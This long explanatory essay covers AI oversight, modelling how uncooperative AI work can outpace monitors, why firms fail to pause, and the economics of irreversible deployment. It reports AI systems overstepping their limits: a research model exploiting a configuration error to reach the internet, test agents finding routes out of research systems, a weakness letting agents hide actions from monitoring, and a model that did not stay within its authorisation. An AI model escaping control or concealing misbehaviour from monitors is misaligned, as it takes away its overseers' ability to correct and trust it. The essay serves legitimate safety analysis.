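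OpenAI has since agreed to a pilot programme that lets four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, examine its unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. However, Apollo will study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material to protect its security or intellectual property. This access should help more with faults that OpenAI has failed to recognise than with faults it would prefer to keep private.

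Interpretability, the attempt to understand a model's internal workings, could help where the model's written reasoning reveals too little. EleutherAI thinks it may give monitors an advantage because a model can't easily control its internal signals. Cold Takes describes the field as at an early stage, able to decode only parts of a modern model. The Medicare and wiki discoveries required only records that a person could read.

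Cybersecurity gives some grounds for optimism. Over about a decade, the typical time an organisation took to detect an intruder fell from around 205 days to 11, according to figures cited by EleutherAI. But throughout that period, organisations found only about 43% of intrusions themselves and heard about the rest from others. Like the table above, these figures leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered.

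### A model of whether oversight keeps pace

More capable AI could help people find faults, but it could also be better at hiding them. EleutherAI has built a mathematical model of these competing effects, and David Johnston did most of the work. The model covers AI systems that help build the next generation of AI, because a fault in them could pass to every later system. Johnston calls work "uncooperative" if a thorough later audit would flag it as misbehaviour and it tends to produce successors that behave the same way.

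The model follows five quantities, given here in simplified notation:

| Symbol | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Uncooperative share of AI work | 5% |
| *h* | Human work relative to AI work | 5 |
| *b* | Misbehaviour that developers know about but haven't fixed | 0.44 |
| *s* | Misbehaviour that they have fixed | 0.56 |
| *e* | Ways to misbehave that monitoring doesn't cover | 1 |

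Only the ratios of *b*, *s* and *e* matter. Developers can see the fraction (*b* + *s*)/(*b* + *s* + *e*) of all misbehaviour, which is 50% at the start. They can block only what they have also learned to fix, so the blocked fraction is

*X* = *s*/(*b* + *s* + *e*) ≈ 28%.

New uncooperative work comes from two sources. People and cooperative AI systems produce some by accident, at a rate *k* that Johnston calls leakage, and existing uncooperative systems reproduce themselves at a rate *r*. After blocking, the amount is

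*U* = (1 − *X*)[*k*(1 − *q* + *h*) + *rq*].

If *F* is all new work, the uncooperative share moves towards *U*/*F* at a speed set by γ, the rate at which new systems replace old ones:

*q*′ = γ(*U*/*F* − *q*).

The prime means change per unit of growth in AI work, where one unit is growth by a factor of about 2.7. Measured this way, the model doesn't require a prediction of how fast AI will develop. Human work stays constant while AI work grows, so *h*′ = −*h*.

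The remaining equations describe the contest between monitoring and concealment:

*b*′ = *m*(1 − *q* + *h*)/*F* − ρ*b* − *b*

*s*′ = ρ*b* − *s*

*e*′ = *n* + *amq*/*F* − *e*

People and cooperative systems document misbehaviour at a rate *m*, and developers fix documented misbehaviour at a rate ρ. New ways to misbehave appear at a rate *n* because there is more AI to watch. Uncooperative systems deliberately add more, and *a* is their advantage over the monitors. The last term in each line accounts for growth diluting what people have already achieved.

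Johnston's central estimates are *k* = 0.062, *r* = 1, *a* = 2, ρ = 1.27 and γ = 1.75, with *m* and *n* both close to 1. With these values, uncooperative work starts at about 5% of new production, the same as its existing share, so that share barely changes. If human work then becomes negligible and everything else stays the same, uncooperative work rises to 8% of new production. Misbehaviour that reproduces itself begins to compound because human work no longer dilutes it.

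In the central case, the uncooperative share eventually settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that Johnston treats as high risk. The equations imply that monitors would by then see only about a third of the misbehaviour, so developers would measure roughly 8% instead of 25%. Tripling monitoring or fixing known problems six times as fast would keep the share below 10%. Even extremely fast repair would leave it at about 8%, because developers can't fix problems they haven't seen.

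### What the model could and could not warn of

Johnston hoped to show that an early warning system for loss of control is possible. He ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, and 35% of the runs stayed below the 10% line. At the point when AI contributed as much as people to building new AI, 60% of the runs in which measured misbehaviour was no higher than today ended well, compared with 29% of those in which it was higher. At the point when AI contributed five times as much as people, the figures were 79% and 22%.

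A sudden deterioration is easier to detect than a slow one, because new uncooperative systems need time to develop ways of hiding. Until they do, monitors record a rise in misbehaviour, even if they catch only a tenth of it. A slow deterioration may produce no such rise. For every run that ended well, Johnston found another that ended badly, although its measured misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the first run's throughout. In the model, a clean record therefore never proves that a system is safe, though a bad record can justify alarm.

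The warning might also come late. Among the runs in which the uncooperative share ended above 20%, half had crossed that level within about 1.4 years of AI matching the human contribution, and a quarter within five months. These times assume that AI work keeps doubling every five months. At that pace, a lag like the one in the Medicare case could take up more than half the time available in the fastest quarter of those runs.

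The numbers deserve little confidence. Johnston assumes that all of today's misbehaviour can reproduce itself. He says this assumption is untrue, though he expects it to become more accurate. If only a tenth of the misbehaviour can reproduce itself, the uncooperative share ends at around 1.5% and the danger largely disappears. He has no strong reason for setting the advantage of concealment at 2 rather than 10. He also considers the model unreliable once the uncooperative share passes 10%, yet its central result is 25%. The model also leaves out the possibility that developers respond to bad news by slowing down, as OpenAI did when it paused some training in 2026, or by spending more on safety.

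There is some support for its prediction that, if monitoring improves, newer audits should find more misbehaviour in an unchanged older model. Anthropic's published safety assessments show this pattern when the company retests the same models with later versions of its audit. Johnston therefore proposes that developers preserve old models and records of their work, and keep auditing them as methods improve. When new audits stop finding anything more, the total gives an estimate of how much the original audit missed. That estimate would come months or years after the deployment, so he suggests using older, better-tested systems to build new AI, which would leave more time to respond.

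## Why noticing does not lead at once to stopping

In Johnston's model, developers fix the misbehaviour they know about at a steady rate. Real organisations can leave a known fault alone for years. In 2026, AI companies paused some of their training within weeks of a warning, and once on the same day. Britain banned asbestos 101 years after one of its factory inspectors warned about the dust. Much of the difference comes from how many people had to agree to stop and what each stood to lose.

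### Between the warning and the decision

Early evidence usually fits more than one explanation. Suppose the bank in the earlier example finds approvals in one district have fallen by two percentage points. Its engineers may suspect the AI system, while the lending department suspects the local economy. Another year of data might show which is right, but the system would keep rejecting applicants in the meantime. People who dislike a warning can also question the motives of whoever gives it. When the heads of leading AI companies asked for slower development in September 2026, Donald Trump and his allies dismissed their concerns as overblown or self-serving, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026).

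Neither of the two insurers would withdraw its faulty system alone, because whoever stops first usually loses the most. A report summarised by Fudan University applies this reasoning to AI developers. A laboratory that paused alone would fall behind technically and commercially, and would achieve little for safety because its competitors would carry on. It therefore proposes a pause that takes effect only if leading laboratories in several countries join and outsiders can verify that they have stopped.

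The people who know about a fault may also lack the authority to stop it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew about the break-in weeks before the Australian government did, but only the government could close the website. Agreements between companies face a similar problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) conceded that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The US government didn't want to slow development, so the companies couldn't count on that support.

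Repairs can also weaken the case for stopping, as Christiano warned. Suppose the bank adjusts its system and approvals in the district return to 60%. The directors may take this as proof that their supervision works. If the adjustment has moved the error to another district, they now have less reason to look for it. The bank was still right to make the repair, but it should have asked what caused the error before treating the matter as closed.

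Better evidence can settle an argument about whether a system is faulty, but it does not help when a company already accepts the danger and keeps going because its rival does.

### Two firms that would both prefer to stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. He said he thought so. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes this exchange and offers a mathematical explanation of the difficulty.

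In the model, two identical firms develop the same technology. Each improves it at a constant speed until it stops, and a firm that has stopped can't start again. Each firm's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's does. The risk of disaster, λ, depends on the more advanced of the two technologies and never falls as that technology improves. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have already built. If only one stops, both still face the risk.

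Let *g* be the rate at which a firm's profits grow when it improves its technology and its rival stands still. By continuing a moment longer, the firm raises all its future profits at the rate *g* and risks losing them all at the rate λ. Against a rival that stands still, it therefore gains from continuing as long as

*g* > λ.

While the risk is this low, each firm wants to continue regardless of what the other does. When λ rises above *g*, each wants to stop, but only if the other stops too.

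Fudenberg and Koh then look for equilibria, in which neither firm could do better by changing its own plan. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both will have stopped by the time λ reaches *g*. A firm that stops then knows its rival will notice, and the rival does best to stop as well once its competitor has stopped. The leading firm never stops earlier than a monopolist would, so competition cannot make the outcome more cautious.

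This looks reassuring until one puts in numbers. Suppose *g* is always 20% a year, while the risk starts at 1% a year and doubles annually (the figures are invented). Both firms stop when the risk reaches 20%, which takes log₂(20) ≈ 4.3 years. The probability of a disaster before then is

1 − exp(−0.01 × (20 − 1) / ln 2) ≈ 24%.

Even with perfect coordination, the firms run almost a one-in-four chance of ruin. A monopolist would run the same risk in this example, because *g* doesn't depend on the rival's technology. The firms weigh a disaster only against their own profits, so the best time for them to stop can be far too late for everyone else.

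### Slow news and mistrust

A firm usually can't see at once that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh therefore model the news as arriving after a random delay. During that delay, the firm that stopped first loses ground to its rival and remains exposed to the disaster. If the news is slow enough, stopping first isn't worthwhile, and there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until the disaster comes.

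How slow the news has to be depends on the firms' incentives. In a version of the model with constant rates, and with λ already above *g*, racing forever can sustain itself when the average delay is longer than

(λ − *g* + *b*) / (*rg*),

where *b* is the rate at which a rival's progress reduces a firm's profits and *r* is the rate at which the firm discounts future profits. A greater danger makes agreement easier, because racing becomes less attractive. Impatience and large gains from further development make it harder.

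With the paper's illustrative values (*g* = 0.5, λ = 1, *b* = 0.25 and *r* = 0.1), the limit is 15 units of time, while the disaster would arrive after one unit on average. Two firms that trusted each other's judgement could therefore race forever only if news travelled extremely slowly. They might still go on too long, because each would prefer to stop second. When news travels fast, the expected overshoot is short and shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

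Mistrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be the kind that never stops, whatever the danger. If news takes two units of time on average and the other values stay the same, the paper's formulas give these results:

| Chance each firm gives that its rival is willing to stop | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both race until the disaster |
| About 9–17% | Willing firms may stop at once, or both may race until the disaster |
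| Above about 17% | Willing firms can stop at once, and racing forever becomes less likely as trust grows |

When each firm has an even chance of being willing to stop, both are willing in only a quarter of cases. Two willing firms then have at most about a 4% chance of racing each other forever. In the other three quarters of cases, at least one firm never stops, and disaster is certain whatever the other does.

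Faster news that a rival has stopped can make things worse. It protects a firm that stops first, because a willing rival will follow sooner, but it also means a firm loses little by racing until it hears that its rival has stopped. In one of the paper's examples, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Willing firms can then stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it takes less than that, stopping becomes possible again.

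This matters for Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies with access like that of employees, which he considers the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Evaluators would shorten the delay, but in the model this helps reliably only when companies are fairly confident that their rivals would reciprocate. A regulator that ordered everyone to stop on the same day would remove the advantage of waiting, provided it could enforce the order.

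The model isolates one cause of delay by excluding others. Both firms know the risk exactly, so they can't disagree about it. In the main version, the danger comes only from developing the technology and ends when development stops. The electricity operator's case is different, because its system does harm for as long as it runs. Fudenberg and Koh leave the possibility of restarting for future work, although AI companies that paused training in 2026 did restart it.

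Competition does not always make firms deploy sooner. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that firms may deploy too early to gain an advantage, particularly when their technologies are similar, but may also wait to learn from a rival's experience. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that beyond a critical market size, firms race for AGI even when achieving it has a negative expected value. All these results come from mathematical models, and how well they fit real AI companies depends on what those companies believe about their rivals, which nobody has measured.

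### What AI companies stopped in 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face and later incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped several kinds of work:

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of such training | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Reinforcement learning in its riskier environments | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August |
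| OpenAI | Training and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, as reported on 28 September |
| Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Neither company stopped everything. According to Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, OpenAI continued smaller training runs to test its models' behaviour and its new safeguards. It also expanded its monitoring, which required extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used.

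The September pause began when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* dates both the discovery and the start of the pause to 20 September. OpenAI then told teams of agents to try to break out of its research systems. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents found previously unknown weaknesses that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired these and resumed training on 1 October, using stored web pages instead of the live internet.

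Outsiders had to take much of this on trust. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had reported other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they hadn't verified this. The repairs make escape harder for agents like those in the test, but a more capable model might find a route the repairs don't block.

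OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests it didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The model had never been released to the public, so no customer had to give it up.

### Calls for a slower pace

In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter on slowing automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reports that they asked the US government to support international work on the necessary technical and legal tools. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei argued that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents with the same faults as those that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful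 CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours, the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace.

Two days later Trump rejected the idea, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). Garekar explains that Trump sees AI as a contest with China and wants little regulation, while Congress is divided. The White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and produced a voluntary accord that recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. Amodei welcomed both in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but neither obliges a company to slow down.

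In that second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next model. He said that no incident had caused it and that it would last longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic had used the time to move staff into security and fix more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) points out that smaller research projects continued, which will recover part of the lost time. A few hours after the announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

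Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model to improve future models for the first 14 days after training it. In the same essay, Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the promise hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would delay such AI by 84 days, and Amodei's recommended wait would delay it by 12 to 18 months.

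Amodei calls the six-week training delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that pace, the 46 weeks left in a year after the delay bring as much progress as about 92 weeks did before.

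A company may still have reason to act alone. Amodei argues that when a company adopts a responsible practice, recruits and customers start to ask other companies for it, and competitors copy it. TheZvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this works well only if Anthropic stays near the front, and that staying there also encourages its competitors to build more powerful systems. Nobody can yet say which effect is larger, but competitors seem more likely to copy practices that are easy to adopt than long delays.

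### One company and a whole economy

The September pause shows how quickly a company can reverse its own decision when circumstances are favourable. OpenAI ran the model, found the fault and had the authority to stop the work without a competitor's consent or a new law. The eleven-day pause was also too short to cost the company its place among its competitors, so it is little evidence of whether OpenAI would pause if that meant falling behind.

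Almost nobody outside these companies depended on what they stopped. Banks, hospitals and programmers kept using the models they already had. The pauses were like the electricity operator postponing an upgrade to its system, which the directors could do in an afternoon. Switching off the system that balances the grid would still mean five months of blackouts. None of the pauses in 2026 tested what would happen if an economy had to withdraw an AI system from thousands of firms. Each firm would need a replacement or trained staff, and many would need them at the same time.

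### How long two bans took

Bans on harmful materials are a closer precedent, because people had to give up something already in wide use. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) describes several such cases. In 1898, the factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that asbestos dust was harming British workers. Officials reviewed the evidence in 1911 and 1917 and found too little to justify further action. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, but only for factories that made asbestos products, and it enforced them poorly. It didn't ban the last common form of asbestos until 1999.

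The diseases often took decades to appear, so the evidence remained open to dispute, and the rules of 1931 may have reassured people that the problem was under control. A Dutch estimate in the same work suggests that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims.

Governments acted faster on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Thirteen years later, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first required only cuts in production. Industrialised countries ended almost all production only in 1996, 22 years after the warning.

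Few companies made CFCs, and they were able to develop substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so a country that gave up CFCs had less reason to fear losing business to one that didn't. In this way the treaty dealt directly with the problem that keeps both firms racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

These intervals are a poor basis for a forecast. The European Environment Agency chose cases in which early warnings proved right and people acted late, so the sample leaves out prompt bans and false alarms. The lengths also depend on which warning and which ban one counts. But the cases show that a ban can come decades after a credible warning, even when the technology changes slowly.

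### Whether the total delay fits the window

To judge whether a deployment is still reversible, the people in charge have to compare the whole delay with the reversal window. Suppose a fault is present from the day of deployment. Engineers take six months to detect it, they need four more to convince the directors, and withdrawal takes another five. (These figures are invented.) The total is

6 + 4 + 5 = 15 months.

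The earlier example gave windows of 24 and 12 months, depending on how fast the reversal cost doubled. A delay of 15 months fits the longer window but misses the shorter one. Faster detection would solve the problem, and so would faster agreement, though only just:

| Case | Detect | Convince | Withdraw | Total | 24-month window | 12-month window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 6 | 4 | 5 | 15 | Fits | Misses |
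| Faster detection | 2 | 4 | 5 | 11 | Fits | Fits |
| Faster agreement | 6 | 1 | 5 | 12 | Fits | Fits with no time to spare |
| Long dispute | 6 | 14 | 5 | 25 | Misses | Misses |

The window opens on the day of deployment, even if the fault appears later. With a delay of 15 months, a fault that begins in the tenth month would not be removed until the twenty-fifth, which is too late for either window. An update could introduce such a fault long after the system had passed its first tests.

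The total includes the five months of withdrawal because the system keeps running during that time and people may become even more dependent on it. If the directors stop dismissing dispatchers and signing new contracts on the day they decide to withdraw the system, the reversal cost may stop rising. Only the ten months before the decision would then have to fit within the window, and they would fit within even the shorter one. The directors could also stop the dismissals in month six, when the engineers first report the fault, and debate the evidence while the remaining dispatchers are still at work.

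## Whether to deploy now or wait

The electricity operator's directors made their most important decision when they deployed the system, before they argued about a fault. They could have waited, but they would have had much less evidence about how the system behaved. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

People can prevent a technology from doing harm only if they know about the harm while they can still change the technology. Collingridge thought this was rarely possible. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). In his example, people in 1908 could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time everyone could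 see these effects, so much else depended on cars that change had become slow and expensive.

Collingridge didn't expect better forecasting to solve this. He advised people to prefer decisions they could correct, where a mistake would come to light quickly, do little damage and cost little to fix. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that he also proposed other remedies, which later writers tend to neglect. These include keeping several technologies available and limiting how far everything else comes to depend on any one of them.

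Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that the ability to correct mistakes costs money, which is wasted if the mistakes turn out to be rare or trivial. People can't know how much to spend on it without some idea of what might go wrong, and in 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes. But Croy also thinks people are seldom completely ignorant. By 1990, for example, they could predict the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could have predicted the effects of petrol cars. With even rough estimates of the danger, they can work out how much to spend on keeping a choice open.

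### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the choice of whether to build on a stretch of wilderness. A society that builds now can't restore the land if it later discovers how much people valued it, but a society that waits can still build next year. A calculation that compares only the expected costs and benefits of building today leaves out this difference. Economists call the missing amount quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment.

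Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, applied similar reasoning to a planned ring road through the public forests around Paris. He showed that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions too often. This is true even of risk-neutral planners, meaning those who would accept a fair bet of any size.

Quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. People who can easily undo a decision can act first and correct it later, and if they will learn nothing by waiting, delay won't improve their decision. Even when all three conditions hold, the benefits of acting sooner may be larger than the value of waiting. Later economists found that the result is less general when people choose how much to build, not just whether to build.

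### A trial or full deployment

Suppose the electricity operator's directors are deciding whether to deploy their balancing system everywhere at once. They are 95% sure that it is sound, in which case it will gain them £20 million. If it is unsound it will cost them £200 million, because they won't be able to withdraw it after the dispatchers have left. (These figures, and the others in this example, are invented.) In millions of pounds, full deployment is worth

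0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 200 = 19 − 10 = 9.

The directors could first run a limited trial in one district. This would delay most of the savings and cut the gain to 12. Let *d* be the probability that the trial exposes an unsound system. If it does, the directors abandon the system and lose nothing. The trial is then worth

0.95 × 12 − 0.05 × (1 − *d*) × 200 = 1.4 + 10*d*.

This exceeds 9 only if *d* is greater than 0.76.

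Now suppose the operator could undo full deployment for £40 million once it found the fault, and would find it with the same probability *d*. Full deployment would be worth

19 − 0.05 × [40*d* + 200(1 − *d*)] = 9 + 8*d*.

That beats the trial at every value of *d*, because the trial gives up 7.6 in expected gains and saves only the expected cost of the reversal, which is at most 2.

| Chance of exposing a fault | Full deployment, irreversible | Trial first | Full deployment, reversible |
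|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 1.4 | 9 |
| 50% | 9 | 6.4 | 13 |
| 80% | 9 | 9.4 | 15.4 |
| 100% | 9 | 11.4 | 17 |

In this example, waiting is worthwhile only because deployment is irreversible, and only if the operator learns something by waiting. A pause without testing leaves the operator 7.6 worse off. A trial that misses half of all faults is also worse than deploying at once.

The example gives a partial answer to Croy. If there is an 80% chance of finding a fault, being able to reverse the deployment raises the best available result from £9.4 million to £15.4 million, so the directors should be willing to pay up to £6 million for that ability. But they can work this out only if they can estimate the danger. If they thought the chance of an unsound system was 2% instead of 5%, even a perfect trial would cost more than it saved.

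Using the same *d* for the trial and for full deployment is also a simplification. Wider use may reveal a fault sooner, but the operator still loses the full £200 million if it finds the fault after the reversal window closes.

### When time alone brings knowledge

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) extend this reasoning to a whole economy. They imagine a risk-neutral planner who decides, for each sector, when to replace an old technology with a new one that improves faster. There may be a disaster, in which the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses. If that happens, some sectors that have adopted it can't go back to the old one. The more productive the new technology has become by then, the more damage it does.

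In their model, the planner learns just by letting time pass. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come. The planner adopts the technology in a sector once the immediate gain exceeds

μ × λ × η × (the lasting loss).

Here μ is the planner's current probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The lasting loss is the present value of the damage plus the output the old technology would have produced, minus the output the new one still produces. If every sector could always switch back, η would be zero and the planner would adopt the new technology as soon as it was better.

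It is usually best to adopt the new technology slowly at first, then faster as the planner grows more confident that no disaster is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial probability of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, and a 50% chance that a sector can't switch back to the old technology. On these assumptions, the planner's estimate of the probability of disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and about 3% after 40. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8%.

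The planner should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly if the damage it could do is larger than its output. A faster-improving technology would do more damage if it went wrong, and so much of its benefit lies in the distant future that a short delay loses relatively little of it. If the damage would be smaller than the output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

In the model, private companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. A government could correct this by taxing use of the technology at a different rate in each sector. It could also let low-risk sectors adopt freely and make the others wait until a set date, an arrangement that Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox.

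The 40- and 60-year figures are illustrative and a poor guide to any actual deployment. The calculations assume the two technologies start out equally productive, so the planner gives up very little by waiting through the early years. Anyone who delays an AI system that already works better than the alternative gives up more. Acemoglu and Lensman also stress how uncertain the inputs are.

### When only use reveals the harm

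In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) challenges the assumption that knowledge arrives with time, which he calls "lab learning". He compares it with "learning by doing", in which society discovers a harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

His model has two periods. Let *b* be the benefit of full adoption in one period, *h* the harm if AI turns out to be harmful, μ the probability that it is, and δ the weight the planner gives to the second period. If the planner can reverse adoption, adopting fully at the start is worth

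*b* − μ*h* + δ(1 − μ)*b*.

The last term is there because full adoption reveals any harm by the end of the first period, and the planner continues only if there is none. The total is positive as long as

μ < (1 + δ)*b* / (*h* + δ*b*).

(Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but his own expression for the payoff gives a plus.)

Suppose, for illustration, that *b* = 1, *h* = 5 and δ = 0.9. A planner who ignored the chance to learn would adopt only if the probability of harm were below 20%. Taking learning into account raises the limit to about 32%. A planner who put the probability at 30% should therefore adopt to learn whether adoption is harmful, despite expecting a loss in the first period.

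If the planner can't reverse adoption, the same experiment can do more damage, because any harm continues into the second period. With the same numbers and a 20% probability of harm, the best choice is to adopt at half the full rate, which may reveal the harm while limiting how much of it becomes permanent. Gans compares each case with one in which the planner can't learn anything. An optimist is a planner who would adopt AI without further information, and a pessimist is one who wouldn't.

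| How people learn of harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Adopt sooner | Optimists adopt more slowly, some pessimists sooner |
| Through tests or the passage of time | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists don't change |

Gans agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that irreversibility is a reason for caution, but he disagrees with them about how people will learn about a technology's risks. Acemoglu and Lensman think people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before it is in wide use, and they leave experiments with early adoption to future research. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for medicines and building materials, but he expects them to work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology.

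Both papers use schools as an example. Gans argues that generative AI may make pupils' work harder to assess and so discourage them at first, yet give them personal tuition in the long run, and no laboratory could observe both effects. Acemoglu and Lensman worry that schools may be unable to give up chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. If both are right, schools belong in the table's most difficult cell, where the harm becomes visible only through use and the use cannot be undone. In that case, a limited first step makes the most sense. Gans recommends something similar in an opinion article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), which favours small-scale experiments over a pause in AI development.

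### Deploying in steps

AI companies often defend early release as iterative deployment, in which they offer a system to some users, fix what goes wrong, and then extend it to more people or harder work. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives examples of obvious faults that testing missed. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved wildly in long conversations, apparently because its developers hadn't expected people to exchange more than a few messages with it. Google's Gemini image generator seems never to have been tested on historical figures. Neither failure had serious consequences, and the companies learned of both from users.

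Wider use can also reveal a subtle fault sooner. In the earlier example, a bank's system wrongly rejected 2% of applicants in one district, and the bank needed 2,400 applications, or a year's worth, to have an even chance of noticing. If the same fault affected twelve similar districts, the bank would collect 2,400 applications in a month. The system would wrongly reject about 48 people by that point in either case, so wider use would give the bank the same chance of noticing eleven months earlier without harming more people.

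The comparison changes if the bank needs, say, five months to withdraw the system. During that time it would wrongly reject another 20 people if it had deployed in one district, or another 240 if it had deployed in twelve. Deploying widely to learn is therefore much safer when the owner can withdraw the system quickly.

Deploying in small steps also works only if those steps reveal what larger ones would do. A trial in one company can't show how thousands of automated companies would fail together, as they do in Christiano's account. It also wouldn't expose a system that behaved well only until it had enough influence to misbehave. Each successful step may lead to more layoffs, which make the next step harder to reverse. And a developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, so it can apply what it learns only to the next model.

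### Rivals and lost benefits

People who want to deploy often say that waiting achieves nothing because a rival will deploy anyway. Suppose a neighbouring grid is about to adopt the same balancing system, and a quarter of the £200 million loss would occur whatever the operator did. Even a perfect trial would then be worth only

11.4 − 0.05 × 50 = 8.9,

slightly less than the 9 from deploying at once. If most of the harm is shared, one company's caution may therefore be worth little. But this argument doesn't apply to harm that falls only on the operator's own customers. The trial might also persuade the neighbour to stop, though competing firms may find it hard to trust each other enough for that.

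Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If a hospital delays a system that would have detected cancers, nothing it learns later will help the patients who died in the meantime. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. The hospital therefore has to compare the patients who would die because it waited with those an unsound system would harm before anyone could stop it, rather than reject deployment only because it is irreversible.

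The forum essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* similarly argues that delaying any action can gradually reduce its benefits or miss the moment when it would have worked. It says waiting can be better than acting now only if people expect to make a better-informed decision later, or expect the action itself to improve.

### Whether faster progress is safer

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) offers a broader argument against slowing down. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of technology in which the risk of an existential catastrophe is 1% a year (an invented figure). If the stage lasts thirty years, the total risk is about 26%. If faster progress shortens it to fifteen years, the total falls to about 14%. If progress stops and humanity stays in that stage permanently, a catastrophe becomes certain in the long run.

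They also expect growth to make people more careful. As a society gets richer, extra consumption matters less to it and its future is worth more, so it will give up more for safety. If this effect is strong enough, the yearly risk first rises with technology, then falls, and faster growth brings the safer period sooner.

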